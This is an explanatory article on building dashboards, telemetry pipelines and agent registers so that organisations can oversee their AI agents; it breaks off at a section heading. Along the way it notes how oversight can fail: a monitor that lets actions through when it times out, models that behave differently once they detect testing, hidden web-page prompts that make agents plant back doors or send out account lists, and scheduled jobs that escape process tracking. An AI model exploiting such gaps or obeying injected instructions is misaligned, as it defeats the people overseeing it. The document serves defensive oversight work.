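# Dashboards for overseeing AI agents across an organisation

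## What is an agent oversight dashboard, and who is it for?

An agent oversight dashboard is software that collects records of what an organisation's AI agents do and displays them to the people responsible for those agents. The format comes from teams that run websites and other online services. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a handbook chapter for the engineers who run its services, defines a dashboard as an application, usually web-based, that gives a summary view of a service's core metrics. The dashboard's makers choose those metrics in advance, based on what its users most need to know. The chapter defines an alert as a notification meant for a human reader and sent through a ticket queue, an email or a pager. Dashboards for agents use the same kinds of summaries and alerts to monitor software that no longer follows a fixed sequence of steps.

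In a mid-2025 McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with AI agents. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) repeat the figure in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a catalogue of 30 agent products, but warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

### What counts as an agent

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop. It plans, acts through tools such as a database or an email account, observes the result and repeats. In an accounts department, an agent might read a supplier's invoice, look up the purchase order, check that the amounts agree and schedule the payment. A chatbot that drafts an email to the supplier is not an agent, because a person still has to send it. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes this as the difference between "copilots" and "autopilots".

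In practice, there is no sharp boundary between agents and other AI systems. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, treat agency as a matter of degree. Staufer and colleagues declined to choose among the rival definitions but still needed criteria for including systems in their index. These included write access to a computer and at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions. An organisation that sets up a dashboard must also decide which systems count as agents, and those it excludes will send no records to the dashboard.

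A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that pass work, messages or files to one another. *Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the tools for running agents, includes a sample log from a refund desk. In the log, a planner agent splits a customer's refund request into a policy check, a call to the refund system and a verification. The next entry, from a separate policy agent, comes about a third of a second later.

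A third-party agent is one that another company builds or runs and that interacts with the organisation's data or systems. Suppose a marketing team sets up an agent in Breeze, a product from the software company HubSpot, by filling in a template. HubSpot supplies the platform and OpenAI supplies the language model, so three organisations contribute to the agent. Staufer and colleagues observe that neither the platform provider nor its business customer can fully see what the other contributes.

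### Monitoring, observability, evaluation and audit

Monitoring means watching for signs chosen in advance, while observability means recording enough about a system that people can later answer questions they had not anticipated. DORA's *Monitoring and observability*, a guide from a research programme on software delivery, makes the same distinction.

In the refund desk example, monitoring could be a rule that raises an alert whenever a refund above £500 goes out without a manager's approval. If a customer then complains, and it turns out that the policy agent had consulted last year's returns policy, the company will need to know how many other refunds went out on the old terms. It can find out only if its records show which document the agent consulted each time.

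Usage of monitoring terms varies, even within Google, by the company's own account. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "monitoring" for any measurement after deployment, including observability. The narrower sense, which excludes observability, is more useful for judging a dashboard, because a product can raise alerts well but keep too little detail for an investigation.

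Pre-deployment evaluation tests a system before it goes into use, mostly under controlled conditions. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why systems still need checking after deployment. The same input can produce different behaviour at different times, and real use brings situations that the testers never staged. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, so they may behave differently in real use. Chan and colleagues add that users and deployers can change what an agent does after the test by connecting tools or altering the prompts. For example, an invoice agent that passed its tests with read-only access is effectively a different system once somebody connects it to the bank.

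An audit reviews a past period or set of cases against stated criteria, preferably through someone outside the team that runs the system. It needs existing records, which a dashboard's stored data may supply. The distinction between auditing and monitoring is still unsettled. Participants at NIST's workshops asked how the two differ and how far anyone could trust a company's monitoring of its own compliance.

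### From servers to agents

Most of this vocabulary is older than language models. According to Rao and colleagues, software developers were converging by 2008 on DevOps, the practice of building quality checks into the whole cycle of development and release. Google's engineers recommend four measurements above all others: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how close the system is to full. MLOps extended automated monitoring to machine-learning systems. These brought a new problem, because a model can get worse without any technical fault as the data it receives drifts away from its training data. Firms have since proposed "AgentOps" for agents.

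The older measurements only partly carry over to agents. On the web, the code HTTP 200 means that a request succeeded. Google's chapter notes that a server can return a success code with the wrong content, and that only an end-to-end test will detect this. This is one of many ways a web server can fail, but it is arguably the main way an agent fails. For example, a refund system may accept an agent's call and return a success code even though the customer was never entitled to the money. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) adds that errors can take time to show, as when an out-of-date memory record at step 3 surfaces as a failure at step 18. It also says that nobody has settled what the unit of observation should be. A single model call is too small, a complete run takes a lot of work to examine, and a statistical picture of many runs needs more repetitions than live operation allows.

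Early tools for agents were built by developers for developers. *A Survey on AgentOps* (2025) found that most of them combined metrics and traces (step-by-step records of a task) with features for working with datasets, running experiments and improving prompts. A compliance officer would have little use for these tools.

Chan and colleagues came at the matter from governance. In January 2024 they proposed three measures to improve "visibility", meaning information about who uses agents, and where, why and how:

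- **Agent identifiers** show whether an agent took part in an interaction, and possibly which one. An identifier might be a header on a request to another company's service, and it can carry an "agent card" that lists the agent's permissions, its goals and the parties responsible for it.
- **Real-time monitoring** examines activity as it happens, so that somebody can flag it or step in. It works best for clear rules, such as limits on tools, leaks of sensitive information and caps on usage, because the decision to flag has to be immediate.
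- **Activity logs** keep selected inputs and outputs for later. They help investigators trace a harm to its source, and they can expose slow damage, such as bias in a hiring agent that shows only across many decisions.

Chan and colleagues stress that monitoring does not require stored logs. A messaging service, for example, can delete a harmful message immediately without keeping anyone's chats. A buyer may therefore acquire a product that blocks bad actions and later discover that it kept no history. The researchers had regulators and the companies that deploy agents in mind, and they called for more study of their proposed measures before anyone put them into force.

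All three now exist in products, but unevenly. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined as of the end of 2025, seven published stable identifying strings and address ranges that let websites recognise them, while six imitated an ordinary Chrome browser. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically. Ten agents gave detailed traces of their actions, while twelve either offered no usage monitoring or only notified users when they reached a limit. The index rests on public information and correspondence with developers, so some features that appear to be missing may just be undocumented.

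Real-time monitoring has come closest to being a standalone product. Microsoft (2026) describes security checks in Copilot Studio, its tool for building agents, that allow or block each tool call before the agent carries it out. Microsoft also offers Agent 365, a platform for managing agents, including those on other companies' systems. Microsoft's documentation shows what the platform offers, but not how often the checks catch anything.

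### Three meanings of "real time"

A check can come before an action, within minutes of it, or after the whole session has ended. People use "real time" loosely, so a buyer has to ask which of these a product provides.

Copilot Studio has a version of the earliest check. According to Microsoft, before the agent acts, the software sends its plan to an outside monitoring system, along with the user's prompt, the chat history and the inputs for each tool. The monitoring system has one second to answer. If it rejects the plan, the agent stops and tells the user. If no answer arrives in time, the agent goes ahead, so a slow or broken monitor lets everything through. Microsoft describes a related arrangement for agents on employees' own machines, including other companies' products such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It checks at the user's prompt, before a tool call and after the tool's response.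 The check after the response can catch a malicious instruction hidden in a web page before the agent acts on it.

It makes sense to measure human responses in minutes. DORA suggests that teams track the share of alerts that staff acknowledge within an agreed deadline, such as 5 or 30 minutes. Either is quick for a failing server, but an agent that takes one step every ten seconds completes thirty steps in five minutes, and one of them may be a payment. Kolt has doubts about conventional monitoring partly because employers and regulators did not design their methods for the speed and scale at which agents work.

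Most observability tools offer review after the session, if *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) is right to class them as inherently retrospective. They collect data for later inspection and do not change what the agent does while it runs. Such review is soon enough to spot a slow decline in the quality of customer emails, but it cannot stop a bank transfer.

### What there is to monitor

Rao and colleagues sort the monitoring of AI systems into six categories. Reviewers drafted a scheme from 23 papers. The team also gave the papers' abstracts to three language models to produce a second scheme, and NIST staff combined the results into a single draft. Three online workshops followed in April and May 2025: one for federal agencies, one for invited outside specialists and a large one for members of NIST's AI Consortium. About 200 outside experts took part, but this count is rough, since the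 three attendance figures add up to 216 and an appendix gives a figure of more than 250. The team revised the categories in response to participants' comments and extended its reading to 87 papers.

The table applies the categories to the refund desk. Rao and colleagues did not survey dashboards, so the last column is a judgement based on what vendors and researchers describe.

| Category | Question | Example at the refund desk | Place on a dashboard |
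|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of refunds that follow current policy | Usual, though often only as task success |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Response times, outages | Usual |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and its output good? | Whether staff understand the agents' decisions | Partial, as ratings of quality |
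| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Customer messages with hidden instructions | Common in security products |
| Compliance | Does it keep to laws, standards and internal rules? | Large refunds without approval | Common, as records for audit |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on customers and workers at large | Rare |

The judgement on the first two rows relies on *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026), which notes that developers typically measure an agent's task success, reward, latency and cost. These measures show little about how the agent did its work. The judgement on security and compliance has less evidence behind it, mainly Microsoft's account of what Agent 365 is for.

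Operational and compliance monitoring took up a smaller share of both the workshop remarks and the literature. Operational monitoring may have drawn few remarks because ordinary software engineering already covers much of it. That doesn't explain the few remarks about compliance, where the difficulties people raised were mostly about what to monitor for. The counts record what specialists talked and wrote about up to mid-2025, so they don't measure what organisations do.

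### Who looks at it

Suppose the refund agents pay the same customer twice. An engineer looks for the step that failed, to answer what Google's chapter calls the two questions of monitoring, "what's broken, and why?" The security team asks whether somebody caused the double payment, for instance with a message that manipulated the planner agent, and whether either agent used access it should not have had. Compliance staff need to know whether the payments broke a rule and whether the company can prove what happened.

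The risk team needs to know how many other agents can pay out money without approval, how large the loss could become, and which of those agents nobody is watching. An executive asks whether the refund desk still saves more than it costs, and whether to extend it or shut it down.

These questions draw on overlapping records but need different displays. DORA lists mixing executive and operational figures as a common mistake and recommends separate dashboards. The double refund belongs at the top of the engineer's screen on the day it happens, but the executive may see it only as part of a monthly average, unless someone in risk or compliance decides that it points to a larger problem.

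## How does an agent's action become an entry on the dashboard?

Every number on the dashboard starts as a record that software made while an agent was working. In this invented example, an insurer uses four agents to settle small household claims. A coordinating agent receives each claim and assigns work to the others. A document reader extracts the facts from the claimant's forms, invoices and photographs. A fraud checker, which belongs to an outside vendor, returns a risk score, and a payment agent sends the money. One morning a customer claims £1,840 for damage from a burst pipe, and the insurer pays her at 10:02:30.

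The record of an agent's action, such as paying a claim, passes through several programs before it reaches a dashboard. Instrumentation, the code that observes a program, records each step as a span, which contains the step's start, end and labelled details called attributes. All the spans for one claim share an identifier that links them into a trace. A collector receives the spans, removes sensitive details and adds useful ones. A database stores the result, and queries turn it into the dashboard's counts and charts.

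### One claim, ten spans

The table shows the trace of the burst-pipe claim, with start times in seconds after 10:02:00. Model providers charge by the token, which is a fragment of text. The costs assume £2 per million input tokens and £10 per million output tokens.

| Span | Parent | Start | Duration | Agent | Operation | Tokens in / out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0.0 | 30.6 s | Coordinator | Handle the claim | | |
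| 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 3.0 s | Coordinator | Model call: plan the work | 2,000 / 300 | 0.7p |
| 3 | 1 | 3.4 | 11.4 s | Document reader | Read the file | | |
| 4 | 3 | 3.6 | 1.2 s | Document reader | Tool: `fetch_documents` | | |
| 5 | 3 | 5.0 | 9.6 s | Document reader | Model call: extract facts | 18,000 / 600 | 4.2p |
| 6 | 1 | 15.0 | 8.0 s | Fraud checker (vendor) | Score the claim | unknown | unknown |
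| 7 | 1 | 23.2 | 2.6 s | Coordinator | Model call: decide | 4,000 / 200 | 1.0p |
| 8 | 1 | 26.0 | 4.4 s | Payment agent | Pay the claim | | |
| 9 | 8 | 26.2 | 1.8 s | Payment agent | Model call: prepare payment | 1,500 / 100 | 0.4p |
| 10 | 8 | 28.2 | 2.0 s | Payment agent | Tool: `issue_payment` | | |

The parent column shows which step started which. Spans 4 and 5 are part of the document reader's task, which is part of the coordinator's task. The four recorded model calls cost 6.3p, and reading the documents accounted for two-thirds of that. The fraud checker's entry has a duration but no cost, because the insurer's own software timed the call from outside.

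Instrumentation normally sends the record of a step, called a span, when the step ends, because its duration and outcome aren't known until then. An agent stuck in a long tool call therefore leaves no record of that call until the call returns or fails. The coordinator's span arrives last, even though it started first.

### A common vocabulary that is still changing

A dashboard can add up token counts across agents only if they all report the counts under the same name. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets formats for telemetry, publishes shared names called "semantic conventions". Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* gives the operation name `invoke_agent` to an agent's task, `chat` to a conversational model call, `execute_tool` to a tool call, and `retrieval` to a document search. In the claim above, span 8 would be `invoke_agent` and span 10 would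 be `execute_tool`.

The conventions also rank attributes by how strongly instrumentation has to supply them. These are the main ones for a span that records the running of an agent:

| Level | Attributes |
|---|---|
| Required | Operation, model provider |
| Required where available or applicable | Agent's name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model; type of error |
| Recommended | Input and output tokens, model that answered, reason the model stopped |
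| Off unless someone opts in | Messages to and from the model, system instructions, definitions of the available tools |

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the messages in the last row, and it warns that they are likely to contain personal data. But the messages also hold the arguments of tool calls. Without them, an investigator reading the insurer's trace may see that `issue_payment` ran for two seconds, but not the amount or the bank account.

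The provider's name is a required attribute, but it can be wrong. Many services accept requests in OpenAI's format while running other companies' models, so the instrumentation has to infer the provider. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the recorded name against the model names and the server's address.

These names are still changing. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), version 1.37 renamed the provider attribute from `gen_ai.system` to `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.39 added conventions for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, and version 1.41 added an operation for whole workflows. In June 2026, version 1.42.0 moved all the generative AI definitions to their own repository so that the working group could revise them at its own pace (Datadog, *OpenTelemetry News*, 2026). Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), written for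 the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, reports that on 21 August the new repository still marked the conventions as "Development" and had no official release.

Two agents in the same company can report the same fact under different names, even if every library is up to date. Under OpenTelemetry's guidance, libraries that already used version 1.36 or earlier should keep emitting the old names until a user switches on the new ones.

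The usual symptom is a wrong chart with no error message. Groves (2026), an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog, warns in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* that mismatched names produce zeros on a dashboard. Groves compared popular libraries in May 2026 and found that Langfuse and OpenInference replaced the standard names with their own, while Spring AI used the right names but sent numbers as text. OpenLIT attached tool calls to the parent span instead of giving each call its own. In that case, a chart at the insurer that counts `execute_tool` spans would show no payments even though the payment agent was still making them.

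Groves calls the ranking personal, and libraries change quickly, so a buyer shouldn't treat it as definitive. It still comes with sound advice, which is to look at the raw spans or run them through Weaver, OpenTelemetry's tool for checking attributes against the conventions. A talk in the October programme of Open Source Summit Europe (2026) still described the field as fragmented.

### How the identifier travels

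The insurer's four agents run as separate programs, so requests between them have to carry the trace identifier. When the coordinator calls the payment agent, the coordinator's instrumentation adds a short header to the request. Under the W3C's Trace Context web standard, this header holds a trace identifier of 32 hexadecimal characters, a 16-character identifier for the calling span, and a flag that shows whether the caller is recording the trace. The payment agent's instrumentation copies the trace identifier into its own spans and records the caller's span as their parent.

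The MCP conventions carry the same information between an agent and its tools, though Wang cautions that not every MCP product emits it. If the fraud checker's vendor ignores the header, the trace stops at span 6. Handoffs among the insurer's own agents can also break the trace.

A trace covers one run, but a claim may take several runs. If the customer sends a missing invoice the next day, the work gets a new trace, and a conversation identifier has to connect it to the old one. The monitoring vendor Honeycomb requires that identifier on every span it groups in its display of agent conversations. OpenTelemetry has also accepted a way to attach an attribute, such as a claim number, to everything a program emits within a given scope, but Datadog noted in June that the software libraries had not yet adopted it.

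### Five places to collect the record

Instrumentation inside an agent is one source among several. The burst-pipe payment leaves different evidence in different places.

| Collection point | What it can record of the claim | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Code inside the agent | The plan, the model calls, the choice of `issue_payment`, the handoff from the coordinator | Programs that a tool starts; any step that the developer did not instrument |
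| Gateway between agents and their models or tools | Each call that passes through, with its model, tokens, delay and result | Planning and file handling inside the agent; calls that take another route |
| Hooks on employees' machines | Prompts and tool calls if a claims handler uses a desktop agent on the same file | The payment itself, which runs on a server; unsupported agents and unmanaged machines |
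| Operating system | The processes that the payment agent starts, the files it opens, the servers it contacts | The purpose of these events, unless a tool also captures the model traffic; anything on the vendor's machines |
| Logs of the payment system | The £1,840, the receiving account, the time, the login that authorised it | The reason for the payment; attempts that never arrived; which agent acted, if several share a login |

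*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and compared 16 ways of producing logs. Most build logging into the agent's own software. A smaller group intercepts activity at a gateway, a protocol or the operating system, and only a few combine the two approaches. The survey excluded product documentation and papers that only introduce a tool, so it describes research rather than what companies have installed.

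The survey also found that the records tend to cover inputs, outputs and timings well but contain little about permissions. The insurer's trace, for example, shows that the payment agent paid £1,840 but contains nothing about its authority to do so. To fill this gap, the log needs to record the relationship between the two parties to a handoff as well as what happened at each end.

A gateway is attractive because one installation covers many teams. Wang, writing for a company that sells gateways, concedes that a gateway cannot supply a complete agent trace by itself. Hooks, such as Microsoft's checks on employees' machines, add coverage of desktop agents.

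For payments, the payment system's log should count for more than the agent's spans. A span can record a successful call when no money moved, or be missing when a payment went through. The insurer can compare its payment ledger with its `issue_payment` spans each day. Any payment without a matching span points to an agent or route that isn't instrumented.

### AgentSight: watching from the operating system

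Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up some software. The agent follows a hidden instruction on a web page and inserts a back door. Instrumentation inside the agent records that a script ran successfully, and the operating system records that a process wrote to a file. Neither record looks wrong by itself. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source tool built to join the two records.

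AgentSight uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the core of an operating system after checking that they are safe. One program attaches to encryption libraries such as OpenSSL and copies the agent's exchanges with its model in unencrypted form. Another records new processes, opened files and network connections. A filter keeps records of the agent and every process descended from it, and discards the rest of the machine's activity.

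AgentSight then matches the model's text to the system's events in three ways. It checks whether a process descends from the agent, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a file name, web address or command in the response reappears in the event. Finally, a second language model reads the combined log in the role of a security analyst and returns a written judgement with a confidence score.

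In the security test, Zheng and colleagues had an agent download and build a software project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, from which the second model identified an attack with high confidence. In another test, AgentSight detected a research agent repeating the same failing web search. It also tracked six coding agents through 3,153 merged events and showed that they were waiting for one another's locked files.

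These cases show that the method can work, but they include only one staged attack and no reported set of harmless sessions for comparison, so they can't be used to estimate a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. The matching is also less certain than the paper's claim to "definitively establish" causes. For example, an agent could schedule a job for the following night. The system's scheduler would then start the process long after the time window, and that process would not be a descendant of the agent's process.

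Zheng and colleagues measured the slowdown with Claude Code on three tasks, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Write code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compile a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure of less than 3% comes from the mean slowdown of 2.9%, but two of the three tasks slowed by more than 3%. With so few runs and no reported spread, the 0.3-second difference in compilation could be chance. The timings also leave out the resources needed to run the second model. Still, a slowdown of a few per cent would rarely justify rejecting the method. Privacy is a harder problem, because AgentSight reads everything that passes between the agent and its model.

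Collection through eBPF is also entering standard tools. OpenTelemetry (2026) announced version 1.0.0 of its own eBPF instrumentation, for Linux applications, on 30 October.

### What the collector removes and adds

Records from any of these places usually go to a collector before they reach storage. In *Datadog Agent Observability natively supports OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, Eom, Groves and colleagues describe a pipeline that can redact, enrich and route records before they leave the company's network.

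At the insurer, redaction might replace each bank account number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. Staff could no longer read the number, but the same account would produce the same code on every claim, so an investigator could still spot one account receiving ten payouts. Free text is harder to redact because a rule can recognise an account number by its format but will probably miss a sentence about the claimant's illness.

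Enrichment adds facts that the agent did not have. The agent conventions include token counts but no price, so the cost column in the claim's trace would be calculated from a price list, either in the collector or in a later query. The collector can also reconcile different names for the same attribute. According to Datadog's *Open Source Hub*, OpenTelemetry's Collector gained a component for normalising generative AI telemetry in May 2026.

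Records can also disappear at the collector. It sends them in batches to save network traffic, releasing each batch when it reaches a set size or after a set time, as Splunk's *Batch processor* explains. Morgado's *Why the OpenTelemetry Batch Processor is Going Away (Eventually)* reports that the standard batching component has problems when a collector restarts, and that current guidance favours batching backed by persistent storage. OpenTelemetry announced the component's deprecation in November 2026. A buyer can ask whether the record of the payment would survive if the collector crashed at 10:02:31.

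### What to keep, and for how long

Sampling means keeping only some of the traces. A system can decide whether to keep a trace when it starts or after it ends. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that instrumentation should supply in time for a decision at the start: the operation, the provider, the requested model, and the server's address and port. None of them shows whether the claim will end in a wrong payment. A decision at the end can take errors and payments into account, but the collector has to hold the whole trace until then.

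Random sampling works well for estimating averages but often misses rare events. If the insurer keeps 10% of traces, it has a 10% chance of keeping any particular fraudulent one. If there are five fraudulent traces, the chance of keeping at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and there would have to be 22 for the chance to reach 90%. The insurer would do better to keep every trace that contains a payment and sample only the rest. The dashboard must then multiply counts from the sampled traces by ten, or it will show only about a tenth of that activity.

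If the storage supplier charges by the gigabyte, the cost depends mostly on whether the insurer keeps the text of the model calls. At 5,000 claims a day and one kilobyte of basic attributes per span, the attributes come to 50 megabytes a day, or about 18 gigabytes a year. At four bytes per token, the text comes to 534 megabytes a day, or about 195 gigabytes a year, which makes it about nine-tenths of the bill. A supplier that charges by the span would charge nothing extra for the text.

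Long tasks are worse, because an agent typically sends its whole history to the model at every step, and the message attribute records it each time. If each step adds *k* tokens, the stored input after *n* steps is *k* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A 50-step task that adds 1,000 tokens per step contains 50,000 tokens of distinct text, but the trace stores 1,275,000. Storing each message once and referring back to it avoids most of this duplication.

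How long records are kept should depend on how long problems take to surface. If the insurer deletes everything after 30 days and a claimant disputes a decision after four months, nobody can reconstruct the decision. Organisations often compromise by keeping the full text briefly and the basic attributes for much longer, within the periods the law sets. But the wording often matters most in disputes that surface late, so the insurer might keep the text for refused claims and large payments longer than for the rest.

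### Making changes to the record detectable

A trace is ordinary data, and an administrator who can edit the database can edit the trace. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. Each record's fingerprint covers the record and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *record*ₙ)

If someone later changes £1,840 to £840, that record's fingerprint no longer matches, and neither do the fingerprints of the records after it. An administrator could recompute the whole chain to hide the change. To prevent this, the insurer can send the latest fingerprint every few minutes to someone the administrator does not control, such as an external auditor.

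Deleting a customer's text from the log would break the chain. The log can instead hold a fingerprint computed from the text and a random value, with the text and the random value stored elsewhere. Deleting both leaves the chain intact and makes even a short text hard to guess from its fingerprint.

The chain protects a record only after it is added. It cannot show that the agent reported its action correctly or that the collector passed on every span. If the collector redacts records before the database adds them to the chain, someone who controls the collector can also alter them before they are added. Signing each record at its source protects it on the way to the chain, but even a legitimate redaction would then invalidate the signature, so the insurer has to redact before signing.

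### From records to charts

A dashboard chart shows the result of a query that reruns at intervals. The query for an hourly payments chart selects spans with the operation `execute_tool` and the tool `issue_payment`, groups them by hour and counts them. The query for a cost chart adds up each agent's tokens and multiplies by the token price.

Such sums can easily count tokens twice. OpenTelemetry recommends recording token counts on the span for an agent's whole task as well as on those for individual model calls. If the span for the document reader's task (span 3) also included its 18,000 input tokens, a query that added up every span would count them twice. Adding cached tokens to the input total would also count them twice, because the conventions already include them in that total.

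To save work, many systems compute running totals, called metrics, and store them separately from the traces. Each combination of labels on a metric needs its own series of numbers, so adding the claim number to a metric for four agents creates up to 20,000 new series a day. Systems therefore cap the number of series. Datadog describes a new Collector component that responds to a surge in series by removing the label that caused it and keeping the data point. The payment total would stay correct, but nobody could break it down by claim, so the claim number should be recorded on the spans instead.

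### How long it takes to reach the screen

The table adds up the longest waits in these steps under one plausible set of assumptions for the insurer, starting when `issue_payment` finishes at 10:02:30.

| Stage | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| The agent's software sends finished spans every 5 seconds | 5 s |
| The collector holds the trace before deciding whether to keep it | 30 s |
| The collector fills a batch | 1 s |
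| The database makes the record searchable | 10 s |
| The dashboard repeats its query every minute | 60 s |
| Total | 106 s |

The payment could therefore appear as late as 10:04:16. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute would have taken about 35 more by then. More than half the delay comes from the dashboard's refresh rate, which is usually the easiest part to change.

When a feed arrives in batches every half-hour, the other delays hardly matter. If an action just misses a batch, an agent taking 20 actions a minute takes another 600 before the next batch arrives, and about 23 more while the database and the dashboard update. The average wait for a batch is 15 minutes. If one action in 20 is a payment of £1,840, the 600 actions include 30 payments totalling £55,200.

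## How does an organisation find out which agents it has?

The insurer's dashboard receives records only from agents that somebody has connected to it. If a claims handler builds a fifth agent that reads customers' emails and drafts refusals, without connecting it, the agent sends no spans and the dashboard can't count it even as an unmonitored agent. The insurer needs a list of its agents from another source to compare with the dashboard. An agent register is such a list, and it also names the people responsible for each agent.

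### Where agents leave traces

Most of the evidence for a first list is already in records that the organisation keeps for other reasons.

| Search | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platform scans | Agents that staff built on services the company uses | Scripts, desktop agents, platforms that nobody connected to the scan |
| Identity and permission records | Accounts, keys and access grants that software uses | Agents that use a person's login or share an account |
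| Network traffic | Connections to known AI services | Models that run on the laptop itself; laptops away from the company network |
| Expense records | Subscriptions and usage charges | Free tools; agents included in software the company already buys |
| Software on devices | Installed products and their settings | Many home-made scripts; agents in a provider's cloud; personal computers |
| Staff declarations | The agent's purpose and owner | Agents that people hide, forget or don't think of as agents |

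Unknown agents tend to turn up where staff can build things quickly. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit industry association, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals. The locations they named most often were internal automation or scripting environments (51%) and language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plugins (47%). Platform scans should find many of the agents on language-model platforms but few of those built as scripts.

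A scan can also start from traces. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes a program that regularly compares the senders of recent traces with the register. If a sender isn't in the register, the program creates an entry marked as pending review and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk level. This would catch an agent that a team instrumented but never registered, but not the claims handler's email agent, which sends no traces.

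Identity records are useful for finding agents because an agent needs permission to reach company data. However, that permission may be registered to a shared account or a person instead of the agent. For *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, Baron (2026) surveyed 228 IT and security professionals, who could choose more than one answer. Among the respondents, 43% said their agents used shared service accounts, 31% said agents used a human user's identity, and 36% said agents had dedicated identities. Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

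Network searches depend on a catalogue of known services. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) reports that Microsoft's tool for these searches has a catalogue of more than 31,000 applications and cannot find any others. It adds that network logs show a connection to a model provider but not the program that made it. An approved application and an unapproved script therefore look alike if they call the same provider.

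### Telling an agent from an ordinary program

Software inventories list products that have installers, so they can miss a working agent that consists of a few dozen lines of Python. Canale and Soulis compared Claude Code with a home-made agent on one Windows workstation, looking for six kinds of evidence: the program's identity, behaviour while running, network connections, installation, settings and history. Claude Code left all six. The home-made agent left two, a connection to the model provider and a command shell it had opened.

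Behaviour alone doesn't reliably identify agents, because ordinary software also connects to remote services and runs commands. Canale and Soulis wrote pairs of programs that behaved identically, except that one contacted a language model and the other contacted a different service. Two simple behavioural rules flagged every program that didn't contact a language model. The researchers' own detector, which also checks which service a program contacts, flagged none of those programs and found each of 12 synthetic agents in most of five runs. They ran the test on a single workstation with agents they had written themselves, so it gives little idea of the detection rate in a real company.

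The detector scans once an hour, and it found an agent that worked intermittently in about one scan in three. If each scan had an independent one-in-three chance of finding the agent, all eight scans in a working day would miss it with probability (2/3)⁸, or about 4%. Hourly scans would usually miss a script that runs once for ten seconds.

### Personal accounts and unapproved tools

"Shadow IT" is the use of technology that an organisation's IT department has not approved, and its AI version has spread quickly. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 study of 48,000 people in which 58% of employees regularly used AI at work. More of them used free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%). Some 44% admitted using AI in ways that broke company policy, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. These figures include chatbots, so they don't show how common agents are, but they suggest that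 expense records and staff declarations will miss many agents.

The hardest case is work that leaves the company. If the claims handler forwards a file to her personal email and gives it to an agent on her own account at home, no company platform, device or invoice will show the agent, though the insurer might notice the forwarded file. If she connects the agent to her work mailbox, the mail system should record an access grant that the identity search can find. Requiring approval for such grants would reveal more of these agents, but it would not stop people copying files by hand.

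Banning the tools may not help much. Canale and Soulis cite a model of workplace AI policy in which prohibition left the risk close to its starting level. Staff would probably declare more agents if the company helped them with registration instead of reprimanding them.

A one-off search also goes out of date, because agents can write scripts, schedule jobs and set up other agents. In Canale and Soulis's model, a fraction *φ* of unapproved tools each create *σ* new ones a month, and the organisation retires a share *δ* of all unapproved tools each month. The number of unapproved tools grows exponentially if *σφ* > *δ*. If one tool in ten created one new tool a month, the organisation would have to retire at least 10% of its unapproved tools every month to prevent exponential growth. Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*, so the model can't show whether any real company has this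 problem.

### What a register entry needs

Here is what the insurer might record for its payment agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | A permanent identifier for the agent, and a new one for each running copy |
| Owner | The claims systems manager, by name |
| Principal | The head of claims, on whose authority the agent pays |
| Permissions | Pay approved claims of up to £5,000 |
| Tools | `issue_payment` |
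| Model | Provider, model name and version |
| Data reached | Claim decisions, claimants' names and bank details |
| End date | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews it |

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish running copies of an agent as well as types of agent. Suppose two copies of the payment agent are running and one still has last month's settings. If both share an identifier, the insurer can't tell which copy made a particular payment. Copies may last only seconds, so software has to issue their identifiers automatically.

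The owner is responsible for how the agent is set up and how it behaves, while the principal, often a different person, supplies the authority for what it does. The owner also needs control over the agent. In an IBM (2026) survey of 2,000 technology executives, two-thirds said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. A sensible owner for the payment agent is someone who can change its settings and switch it off. A vendor runs the fraud checker, so the insurer needs the vendor's cooperation to fill in some fields.

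### How the link to a person breaks

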